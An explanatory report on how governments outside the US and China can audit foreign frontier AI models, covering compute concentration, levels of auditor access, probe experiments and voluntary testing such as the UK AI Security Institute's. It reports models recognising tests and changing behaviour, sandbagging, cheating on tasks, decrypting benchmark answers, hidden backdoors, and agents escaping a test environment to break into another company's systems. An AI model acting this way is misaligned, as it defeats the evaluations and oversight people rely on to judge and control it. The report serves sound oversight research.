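# How governments can audit AI models that a few foreign firms build

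## Who builds the most capable models, and why most governments are outsiders

In a government audit of an AI model, a state body, or someone acting for one, independently checks what a developer has built and what the developer claims about it. States already run comparable checks on aircraft, medicines and banks. But companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, while hospitals, schools and government offices across the world use them. Regulators in other countries have to judge foreign systems that they can examine only as far as the developer, or the developer's own government, permits.

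The systems at issue are foundation models, large AI models that learn from broad data, such as text and images from the internet, and serve as the base for many products. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. In training, computers adjust a model's weights, a very long list of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. The trained weights define the model, and anyone who has them can run it and study its workings. Most leading developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send queries to the developer's computers and receive answers. Some developers instead publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

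An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. METR, a non-profit, gives AI systems software tasks and records how long a human expert would need for each. A model's score is the length of task it completes at least half the time. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) reports that in May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, but warned that its tasks could not measure reliably above 16 hours. An audit is a broader check of a developer's model, claims or practices against a stated standard, and it may combine evaluations with documents, interviews and an inspection of the model's weights.

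A model's home government is the government of the country where its developer is headquartered. Every other government is an outside government for that model. For example, the US government is the home government for OpenAI's models and an outside government for Alibaba's.

### How concentrated development is

Five American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, probably have more computing power for AI development than any others, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI cautions that the developers with the most computing power do not necessarily build the best models. In its database of notable models, the seven with the highest estimates of training computation all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, Our World in Data reported in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra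 has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. However, about half of the notable models have no estimate, and many of these are among the newest leading models, so the ranking may leave out rivals. Poleg added up the database's estimates by country in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of the computation behind frontier models.

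Estimates of the United States and China's combined share of AI computing power range from about 80% to about 90%, depending on the method. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, attributes the higher figure to Epoch AI. It matches the breakdown in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which gives the United States 75%, China 15% and the European Union less than 5%. Epoch has since traced chips through customs records, and estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, using the same data. China has 18% of the world's AI chips but much less of the computing power, because its companies depend on weaker chips.

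The Chinese figures are less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts by owner rather than by location, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors, which would be about a third of China's total. Federal Reserve economists (2026), who used Epoch's data on large computing clusters, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. Even with this uncertainty, the other countries together have between a tenth and a fifth.

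Cost keeps most governments from building frontier models. Training one is forecast to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney. Beyond the final training run, a developer also pays for experiments and for the computers that answer its customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The European Commission's technological sovereignty package of June 2026 aims at about $490 billion of investment over a decade, spread over semiconductors, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. That averages about $49 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI alone planned to spend on computing in 2026. When Nolan wrote about the package, the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from.

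National shares do not show which governments have hardware on their own soil, where their laws are easiest to enforce. To map this for *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed every "cloud region" (a cluster of linked data centres near a named city) of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023. They also recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered AI chips. They classed the A100 (2020) and H100 (2023) as suitable for training models and the V100 (2017) as suitable mainly for running finished ones, which gave them three tiers below the two leaders.

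| Group | Countries in October 2023 | AI chips for rent | Where the government could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2 | Training chips in many regions; only the US had several regions with H100s | Training and use |
| Compute North | 15, all in the Global North except India | A100s; H100s only in the Netherlands | Training in local data centres, and use |
| Compute South | 13, all in the Global South except Switzerland | V100s only | Mainly use |
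| Compute Desert | All others | None | Neither, through local public cloud hardware |

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a later Oxford census, which added three European cloud companies, found AI chips in 33 countries. Twenty-four could support training models, and nine could only run them. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

Both censuses make the countries in the middle look more capable than they are. Lehdonvirta and colleagues recorded the type of chip in each cloud region but not the number, which cloud companies treat as confidential. They also left out private clusters and Google's own chips. One region with some A100s was enough to put a country in the Compute North, while a single Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. The Compute North therefore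 includes many countries where somebody could train a model but no frontier developer does.

### From concentration to poor auditability

When a model's weights are in another country, a government ordinarily uses the model through the API, as customers do. The developer decides which version the government can use and on what terms. Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how mid-sized states can secure access to AI, argues that young companies still changing their prices and products set the terms of ordinary API access, and that buyers usually cannot enforce them. A government can also lose access. For part of June 2026, a US order stopped foreign access to Anthropic's two most capable public models, and an evaluator abroad who was halfway through testing one of them would have had to stop.

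Inspectors can normally check a laboratory's result by repeating the experiment, but no outside government except China's could come close to repeating a frontier training run. LUMI, the European supercomputer in Finland that Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe as a possible alternative to commercial cloud services, has 11,912 AI chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 140 times as many even if every LUMI chip matched an H100. According to the United States Studies Centre, France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have each put billions into domestic AI, and none has produced a model that performs like the leading American or Chinese ones. Even with enough money, a government would also need the developer's data and code, and a second run on the same recipe would yield different weights.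 Rebuilding a model is therefore a poor substitute for access, and an auditor with good access would not need to do it. A country without a frontier developer mainly lacks a point of comparison and people with experience of building such models.

Those people are scarce outside the two leading countries. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, studied more than 10,000 researchers who published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that three-quarters had employers in the United States or China, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). The figure includes researchers of every kind, so it is a poor guide to how many could audit a frontier model, but the group who have trained one is certainly smaller and more concentrated. Emigration explains part of the shortage elsewhere. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America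 First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, puts foreign nationals at over half of the researchers at top AI companies. Governments that want such people back must outbid employers who compete hard for them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made very large pay offers to researchers he hoped to hire and hand-delivered soup to them.

A government without access to a model can still demand it as a condition of selling there, if its market is valuable enough. Lehdonvirta and colleagues name the European Union as the case where this works, because its customers matter to the developers. A small country that bans an unaudited model deprives its own hospitals and companies of the product, while the developer loses little revenue. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper on what smaller powers can do about dependence on the two leaders, argues that whoever controls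 the computing power and the models can disregard a state's rules when that state has no alternative. Even allies of the developer's home government can have difficulty getting access. Australia, a close US ally, waited two months for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted cybersecurity organisations. Leicht argues that a country has reason not to cut off its customers, because doing so would ruin its credibility and its companies' export business for years. But a developer can keep selling and refuse inspection without taking that risk.

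This section has so far covered models that people outside the company can use, but developers also run models they have not released. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of public models in capability. Release takes time because staff spend weeks teaching a new model to refuse harmful requests and making it cheaper to run. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. Before a release, employees use the new model for their own work, which is mostly building more models. The Institute expects the gap to widen because companies now often give a strong model to a few trusted partners well before releasing it to the public.

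Even a two-month gap means that an audit of the best public model describes a system its developer has already surpassed, and auditors cannot reach the successor through the API. Bello recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. Roughly half of the results were unconfirmed when OpenAI released them. Mathematicians abroad could check the proofs, but they could not query the model that wrote them.

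Even home governments can see little of the models that companies have not released. The US executive order of June 2026 on testing sets up a voluntary scheme for models that developers plan to release to others. It also provides for talks about models still under development, but the America First Policy Institute finds it unclear whether those talks include any access. The institute also says that the US government has no sight of some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model. China's 2023 rules exempt unreleased systems, although the first draft covered them. Secrecy inside companies is thus a separate obstacle from the developer being abroad, and outside governments have to rely on the home government to remove it by law.

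### Whether few developers make oversight easier

Concentration also makes inspection easier, because an agency can visit five or ten frontier developers but would miss most of them if there were thousands. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) extends this argument to hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to hide and copy, but training a large model takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw megawatts of electricity, so a state can observe, measure and restrict it. The supply chain is even more concentrated than the industry it serves. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A government with authority over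 those five could require them to report large training runs or to refuse service to a developer that had not passed a check. Sastry and colleagues recommend pilot studies before anyone relies on such measures at scale, modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union showed that seismographs could detect nuclear tests.

The argument is sound for a home government. How far it applies to other governments depends first on the computing hardware in their territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a Compute North country could require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before training begins in a local data centre. But they also learned from interviews that developers outside the United States could usually train in American cloud regions with little loss of performance, which is one reason the hardware stayed there. A strict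 rule in one Compute North country would therefore tend to send training elsewhere. Countries with only older chips have a real power to control which models run on local machines, but they can use it only after training has ended. Rich countries in the Compute Desert may find other means, such as diplomacy or a state-owned data centre, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues see few prospects for poor ones.

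Hosting the hardware gives a government less control than it appears to. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States to examine who operated each one. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56%. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of value overall. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so a data centre in one country can answer to two governments. Which government prevails depends on enforcement and on the company's cooperation. The figures are rough because the researchers used investment as a proxy for computing power, stopped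 collecting data in 2024, and could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Still, it is fairly clear that the small number of operators, which makes oversight convenient, also extends the US government's reach into other countries and weakens that of the host governments.

Some outside governments have bargaining power through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan is home to TSMC. Leicht urges such countries to use their positions in the supply chain and to negotiate jointly. The small number of developers helps here, since a coalition needs to reach terms with only a handful of companies. One good audit could also serve many states if those with access shared the results. Concentration therefore makes inspection less work for governments that have the right to inspect, but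 it doesn't give other governments that right.

AI models would not necessarily be easier to audit if twenty countries had frontier developers. Each government would still be an outsider to most of the models, and would have many more models to check. But more governments would have their own experts, and could offer access to domestic models in exchange for access to foreign ones.

### Harm crosses borders and inspection rights do not

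A regulator's inability to inspect a foreign product matters more for frontier models than for many other products, because some of the damage these models could do would spread beyond the countries that build or use them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox's more than 200 million users. A government that kept the model off every computer in its territory would not have protected its citizens from an attacker abroad. Similarly, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the resulting epidemic would not stop at the border of the country that had licensed the model.

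Under international law, Richardson and colleagues note, a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct that has substantial effects on its territory, but such a claim does not give it access to a data centre in another country. In practice the developer makes the first judgment about such dangers on everyone's behalf. Anthropic's original threshold for chemical and biological weapons was a model that could "significantly help" certain groups to make and use them. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that its new model met this threshold if the wording was read very literally, but maintained that the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. The company may well have been right, but no outside government had any part in the decision.

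The most serious scenarios involve models that nobody outside the developer has seen. Bello cites a September 2026 paper in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors warn that developers will first use systems that automate AI research internally, and that this automation could proceed without outsiders noticing. The European Commission and leaders from 29 countries have backed a call by Finland and Norway for an institution that could bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Bello objects that states cannot respond if they have not agreed on a threshold and do not know that a model has crossed it.

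## What an inspector needs: access, data and computing power

An inspector who can only send questions to a model can see how it answers them, but usually needs more to establish whether the model has a dangerous ability that ordinary questions do not bring out, or whether its developer trained it on the answers to a test. Researchers discuss this need mainly in terms of access, meaning how much of the model and its development records the inspector can examine. The inspector also needs data, such as a large number of the model's replies, and computing power to analyse it. A government that cannot get enough access may be able to compensate partly with more data and computing power, and researchers have begun to measure how much.

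### What each level of access can answer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows its terms for levels of access from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word of its reply. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers each layer computes from an input) and its gradients (which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output). It also allows fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The paper adds the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how the developer built and deployed the model.

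| Access | What the auditor can use | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Test questions, hand-written attempts to get round safeguards | How well does the model do these tasks? Does it give harmful answers to these prompts? |
| Grey-box | Word probabilities and attacks guided by them | How likely is a harmful answer that seldom appears? |
| White-box | Automated attacks, study of the internal activity, fine-tuning | Does the model have a dangerous ability that prompts do not bring out? |
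| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Were the test answers in the training data? Do the developer's public claims match its internal results? |

An auditor with black-box access, who can only query the model, has a poor basis for general conclusions because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues note that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The auditor also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

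Developers can solve some of these problems without revealing the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts as black-box access several things that ordinary customers do not get: a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests; the option to switch off the filters; copies of the model from earlier in training; and the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. With a helpful-only version, an evaluator can tell whether a model cannot answer a question about weapons or merely declines to.

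Auditors need fewer queries if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to words. If a model gives a harmful one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who reads only the replies will probably need thousands of queries to see it. An auditor with access to the probabilities can see how likely that answer is after one query.

Researchers define some of these terms differently. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues list it under grey-box access. An agreement that promises a government "grey-box access" should therefore list the techniques it allows.

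A government can use white-box techniques without holding a model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. Secure hardware may make this arrangement easier to trust. If the model is open-weight, a government can do all the white-box work on its own computers, but it still lacks the training data and internal documents unless the developer releases them.

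### Information, time and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not spell out what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to use both.

At Access Level 1, evaluators can query the model before release, including the helpful-only version, and get the other black-box extras. The developer also discloses the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), the sensitive subjects in the training data and a summary of its own test results. Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, the filters' output for each message and a detailed description of the developer's test methods. At Access Level 3, evaluators also get activations,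 gradients, the filters themselves, a breakdown of the training data and the full internal test reports.

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the Code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They suggest the first level for minor updates and low-risk models, the second for significant jumps in capability, and the third for still larger advances, where the decision to release may depend on the evaluation's result. This is their own reading of the Code, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. Based on public information about what companies had provided by January 2026, they judged the second level to be clearly within the companies' reach. They knew of no outside evaluator who had by then tried white-box methods on a closed model. Their levels rank what evaluators receive, unlike the assurance levels proposed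 for private audits, which rank how much confidence an audit supports.

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses with existing tests, but they usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

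Investigations after an incident can be just as constrained. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

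### The argument over black-box audits

Companies have long preferred outsiders to test a system's outputs. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, writing in January 2024, called this claim unsubstantiated. Until then, the known external audits of leading closed models had relied on black-box access, with at most limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits also need white-box and outside-the-box access, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had so that readers can interpret the results.

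Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access. Such access works for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and gives evidence about the specific system under audit, which documents alone may not. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more.

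A 2025 auditing game, in which one group of researchers built a flaw into a model and others tried to find it, supported the case for deeper access. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which it needed. Deep access does not guarantee success, however. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Testers could not reliably identify models that hid their abilities, even when they could examine the internals and train the models further.

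### Measuring what can replace access

Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power together to see whether an auditor could use more of one to make up for less of another. For each audit task, they used a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor and produces a verdict from whatever the auditor could see. They trained probes 64 times for every combination of access level ℓ, number of queries n and probe size p, and recorded the performance P(ℓ, n, p). If P is the same with much access and few queries as with little access and many queries, that many extra queries can make up for the difference in access.

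"Compute" in this experiment means the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. It measures how complex the auditor's analysis can be, not how many chips the auditor owns.

The first two tasks used very small target models, with fewer than 900 weights each. They take five numbers as input and make a yes-or-no prediction. In the first task, the auditor estimates a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

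Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

If a model would approve 60% of loan applications from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers with gaps of various sizes and used probes to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs.

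The second task simulates a dishonest developer who receives one input from the auditor but returns the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues chose a substitute input that was close to the original but led the model to make the opposite prediction with similar confidence. They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen manipulated response than to a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

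When the probe had only the predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, even with 1,400 queries per model and the largest probes. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the last of the model's three hidden layers (the layers of computation between input and output) raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first by 0.05. The first layer, being closest to the input, probably retains details that later layers lose, which helps to show whether the developer used the input that the auditor sent. With full access, AUROC averaged only about 0.7, but that average includes runs with a single query per model, where the probes did little better than chance. Using more than about 100 queries improved the results only slightly.

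This test assumes that the developer hands over the true activations for the substituted input, but a developer could forge those too. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers of activations are harder to fake than one answer, but an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to catch the forgery.

The third task, lie detection, used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

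With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe's average AUROC was 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer it was 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer it was 0.98. The 0.90 already includes some grey-box access, because the probe received a summary of the word probabilities. With only the text of the replies, it scored 0.86.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
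|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

The average advantage of the hidden layer comes mostly from Qwen. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities did better than 100 transcripts with a hidden layer, and for Gemma the two were about equal. So more data made up for the missing layer on two of the four models, but an auditor could not have known in advance which two. Each additional hidden layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

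The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the original kind and 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question, and the model lied by choosing a different answer from its usual one. There the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. When the probes had access to hidden layers, training them on more transcripts of the original kind lowered their scores on new kinds by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had adapted too closely to one kind of lie, and may partly have detected the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model deceives without being told to.

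### How far the results apply to frontier models

The first two tasks are weak evidence about frontier models, partly because the classifiers are so small. Goyal and colleagues also trained their probes on more than 1,000 similar classifiers for which they knew the right answers, and no government will have 1,000 versions of a frontier model with known faults. The lie-detection task is more realistic, but it covers only one kind of audit and takes its lies from a benchmark.

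The experiment also gave the auditor outputs, probabilities and activations, but not fine-tuning, training data or internal documents, which are some of the most important kinds of access. Nor could the auditor choose new questions based on earlier answers. Better methods might get more from the same resources, so a low score does not prove that a task is impossible. The reasons behind the results probably apply to much larger models better than the numbers do. In such a model, an auditor can still measure an average of outputs from the outputs themselves, and a bare yes or no will still give little evidence about which input produced it.

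Goyal and colleagues needed only modest hardware. To record the internal activity, they ran the transcripts through the four models on one to three Nvidia chips at a time, which took about seven chip-hours in successful runs. Training the probes took another 458 chip-hours, but that covered 71,680 runs, far more than one audit would need. Many governments could afford to examine open-weight models of this size. Larger models need more chips, and with a closed model the developer has to run the analysis or give the government a way to run it.

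### When a model recognises a test

The results of a black-box audit match how a model behaves in practice only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Cen and Alur wrote that this match is guaranteed, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and some change their behaviour as a result.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank explainer, describes how this could distort results. A model might underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities to avoid restrictions or retraining. On a test of behaviour, it might appear more honest or cooperative than it is in use. It may also behave worse in a simulation than in use if it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

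To measure how well models can tell tests from real use, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use for *EvalDetectBench*. They asked 12 models whether each record came from a test. The AUROC, here the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

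These scores show what models can do when someone asks them directly, and a model may be less likely to notice a test unprompted. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and their records of real use came from public sources that may differ from a company's traffic. But a separate study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), also found evidence of this ability in models' internal activity. A simple probe could use that activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

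It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its performance substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

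*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, could complete a task by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. The finding may fit the OpenAI result, since the line told the model both that it was in a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

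Anthropic's own figures suggest that models often recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which used tools for reading the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from automated behaviour audits, these tools linked the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%. According to cheema, the report gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

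Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe the more likely an unsafe model is to pass too. Suppose a safe model always passes a test and an unsafe one passes one time in ten. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by ten. If the unsafe model can recognise the test and passes nine times in ten, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. More queries reduce sampling error, but they do not help if the model recognises them all as tests.

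The OpenAI comparison shows that a bad result can also mislead. Capability tests are somewhat more reliable, because a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks, but it can cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, so its score in those cases did not measure skill at finding information.

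White-box access offers a partial remedy when a model suspects it is being tested. Ivanov quotes an Anthropic report which found that misaligned behaviour increased moderately when the company suppressed one of a model's internal representations of being in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of the model. But the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no white-box access. If so, only Anthropic could check whether awareness of the test was affecting the results.

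### What a government can exchange for access

Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", while Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes substitute for one another. The two groups compare different resources, and who is right depends on the question the government wants to answer.

A government with only API access can measure a model's average outputs well by making more queries. This applies to fairness gaps, and should also apply to how often the model makes errors in the national language or refuses lawful requests. The developer sets the terms of API access, so a government could offer to go without the model's internals in return for higher query limits and a fixed version of the model. This would reveal fewer of the developer's secrets than inspecting the internals.

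When a government is trying to detect deception, more data can only partly make up for less access to the model. Thousands of transcripts can sometimes replace access to a hidden layer, but a government that can get word probabilities, or activations from one layer, should ask for them. In the lie-detection experiment, access to one layer gave most of the benefit of full access. The government also needs examples of the kind of deception it is looking for, and the poor results on new kinds of lies suggest that it should collect varied examples rather than many similar ones.

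Some questions cannot be answered with any realistic number of queries. For example, a backdoor might be triggered only when the input contains one particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, and trying them all at a million queries per second would take around ten billion years. White-box methods can narrow the search, though they may still miss the backdoor. A government also cannot establish from ordinary replies what was in the training data, whether the developer withheld a bad test result, or whether a model that recognises every test would behave as well in use.

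## Testing by agreement with the developer

A government can ask a foreign developer for more access to a model than customers get. Under a voluntary testing agreement, the developer gives government specialists access before the model's release, and they report their findings in time for the developer to act on them. The main example is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), because foreign firms build nearly every model it tests.

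AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak, who did not want companies to judge their own work, announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. Parliament has never given AISI the power to require companies to hand over models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

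### How a voluntary test works

The government and the developer usually begin with a memorandum of understanding, which records what each intends to do but is not legally binding. OpenAI signed one with the British government in July 2025, agreeing to share technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind's memorandum with AISI, from December 2025, covers joint research and sharing models and data. AISI's American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release.

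The developer decides which version of a nearly finished model to offer testers, and when. Testing before release has to fit between that date and the launch, so late access or an early launch shortens it. The developer usually keeps the weights on its own computers, and the testers send queries over a private connection.

A developer can agree to give testers much more access than an ordinary customer gets. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily had AISI and CAISI examine their safeguards in 2025. By Anthropic's account, the testers could use versions of its models with and without safeguards, see the scores its filters gave to messages, and read internal documents on how the safeguards worked. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and a helpful-only model. In the scheme that Charnock and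 colleagues proposed for the EU, this access would cover all of the first level and part of the second.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses its own tests. It lists its main subjects as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, and says it cannot publish all its methods because the work is sensitive. Secrecy also keeps developers from training a model on the questions. In chemistry and biology, AISI compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. In its autonomy tests, models attempt tasks that include simplified versions of doing AI research and copying themselves to other computers.

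The testers then report to the developer, which can fix a fault and send back a new version for more testing. AISI publishes some results, either for one model or combined across many. How much a developer can remove from an outsider's report depends on their agreement. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript of a parliamentary committee hearing, Byrne (2026) complains that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Such cuts may protect real secrets, but readers cannot tell whether they also hide a bad result.

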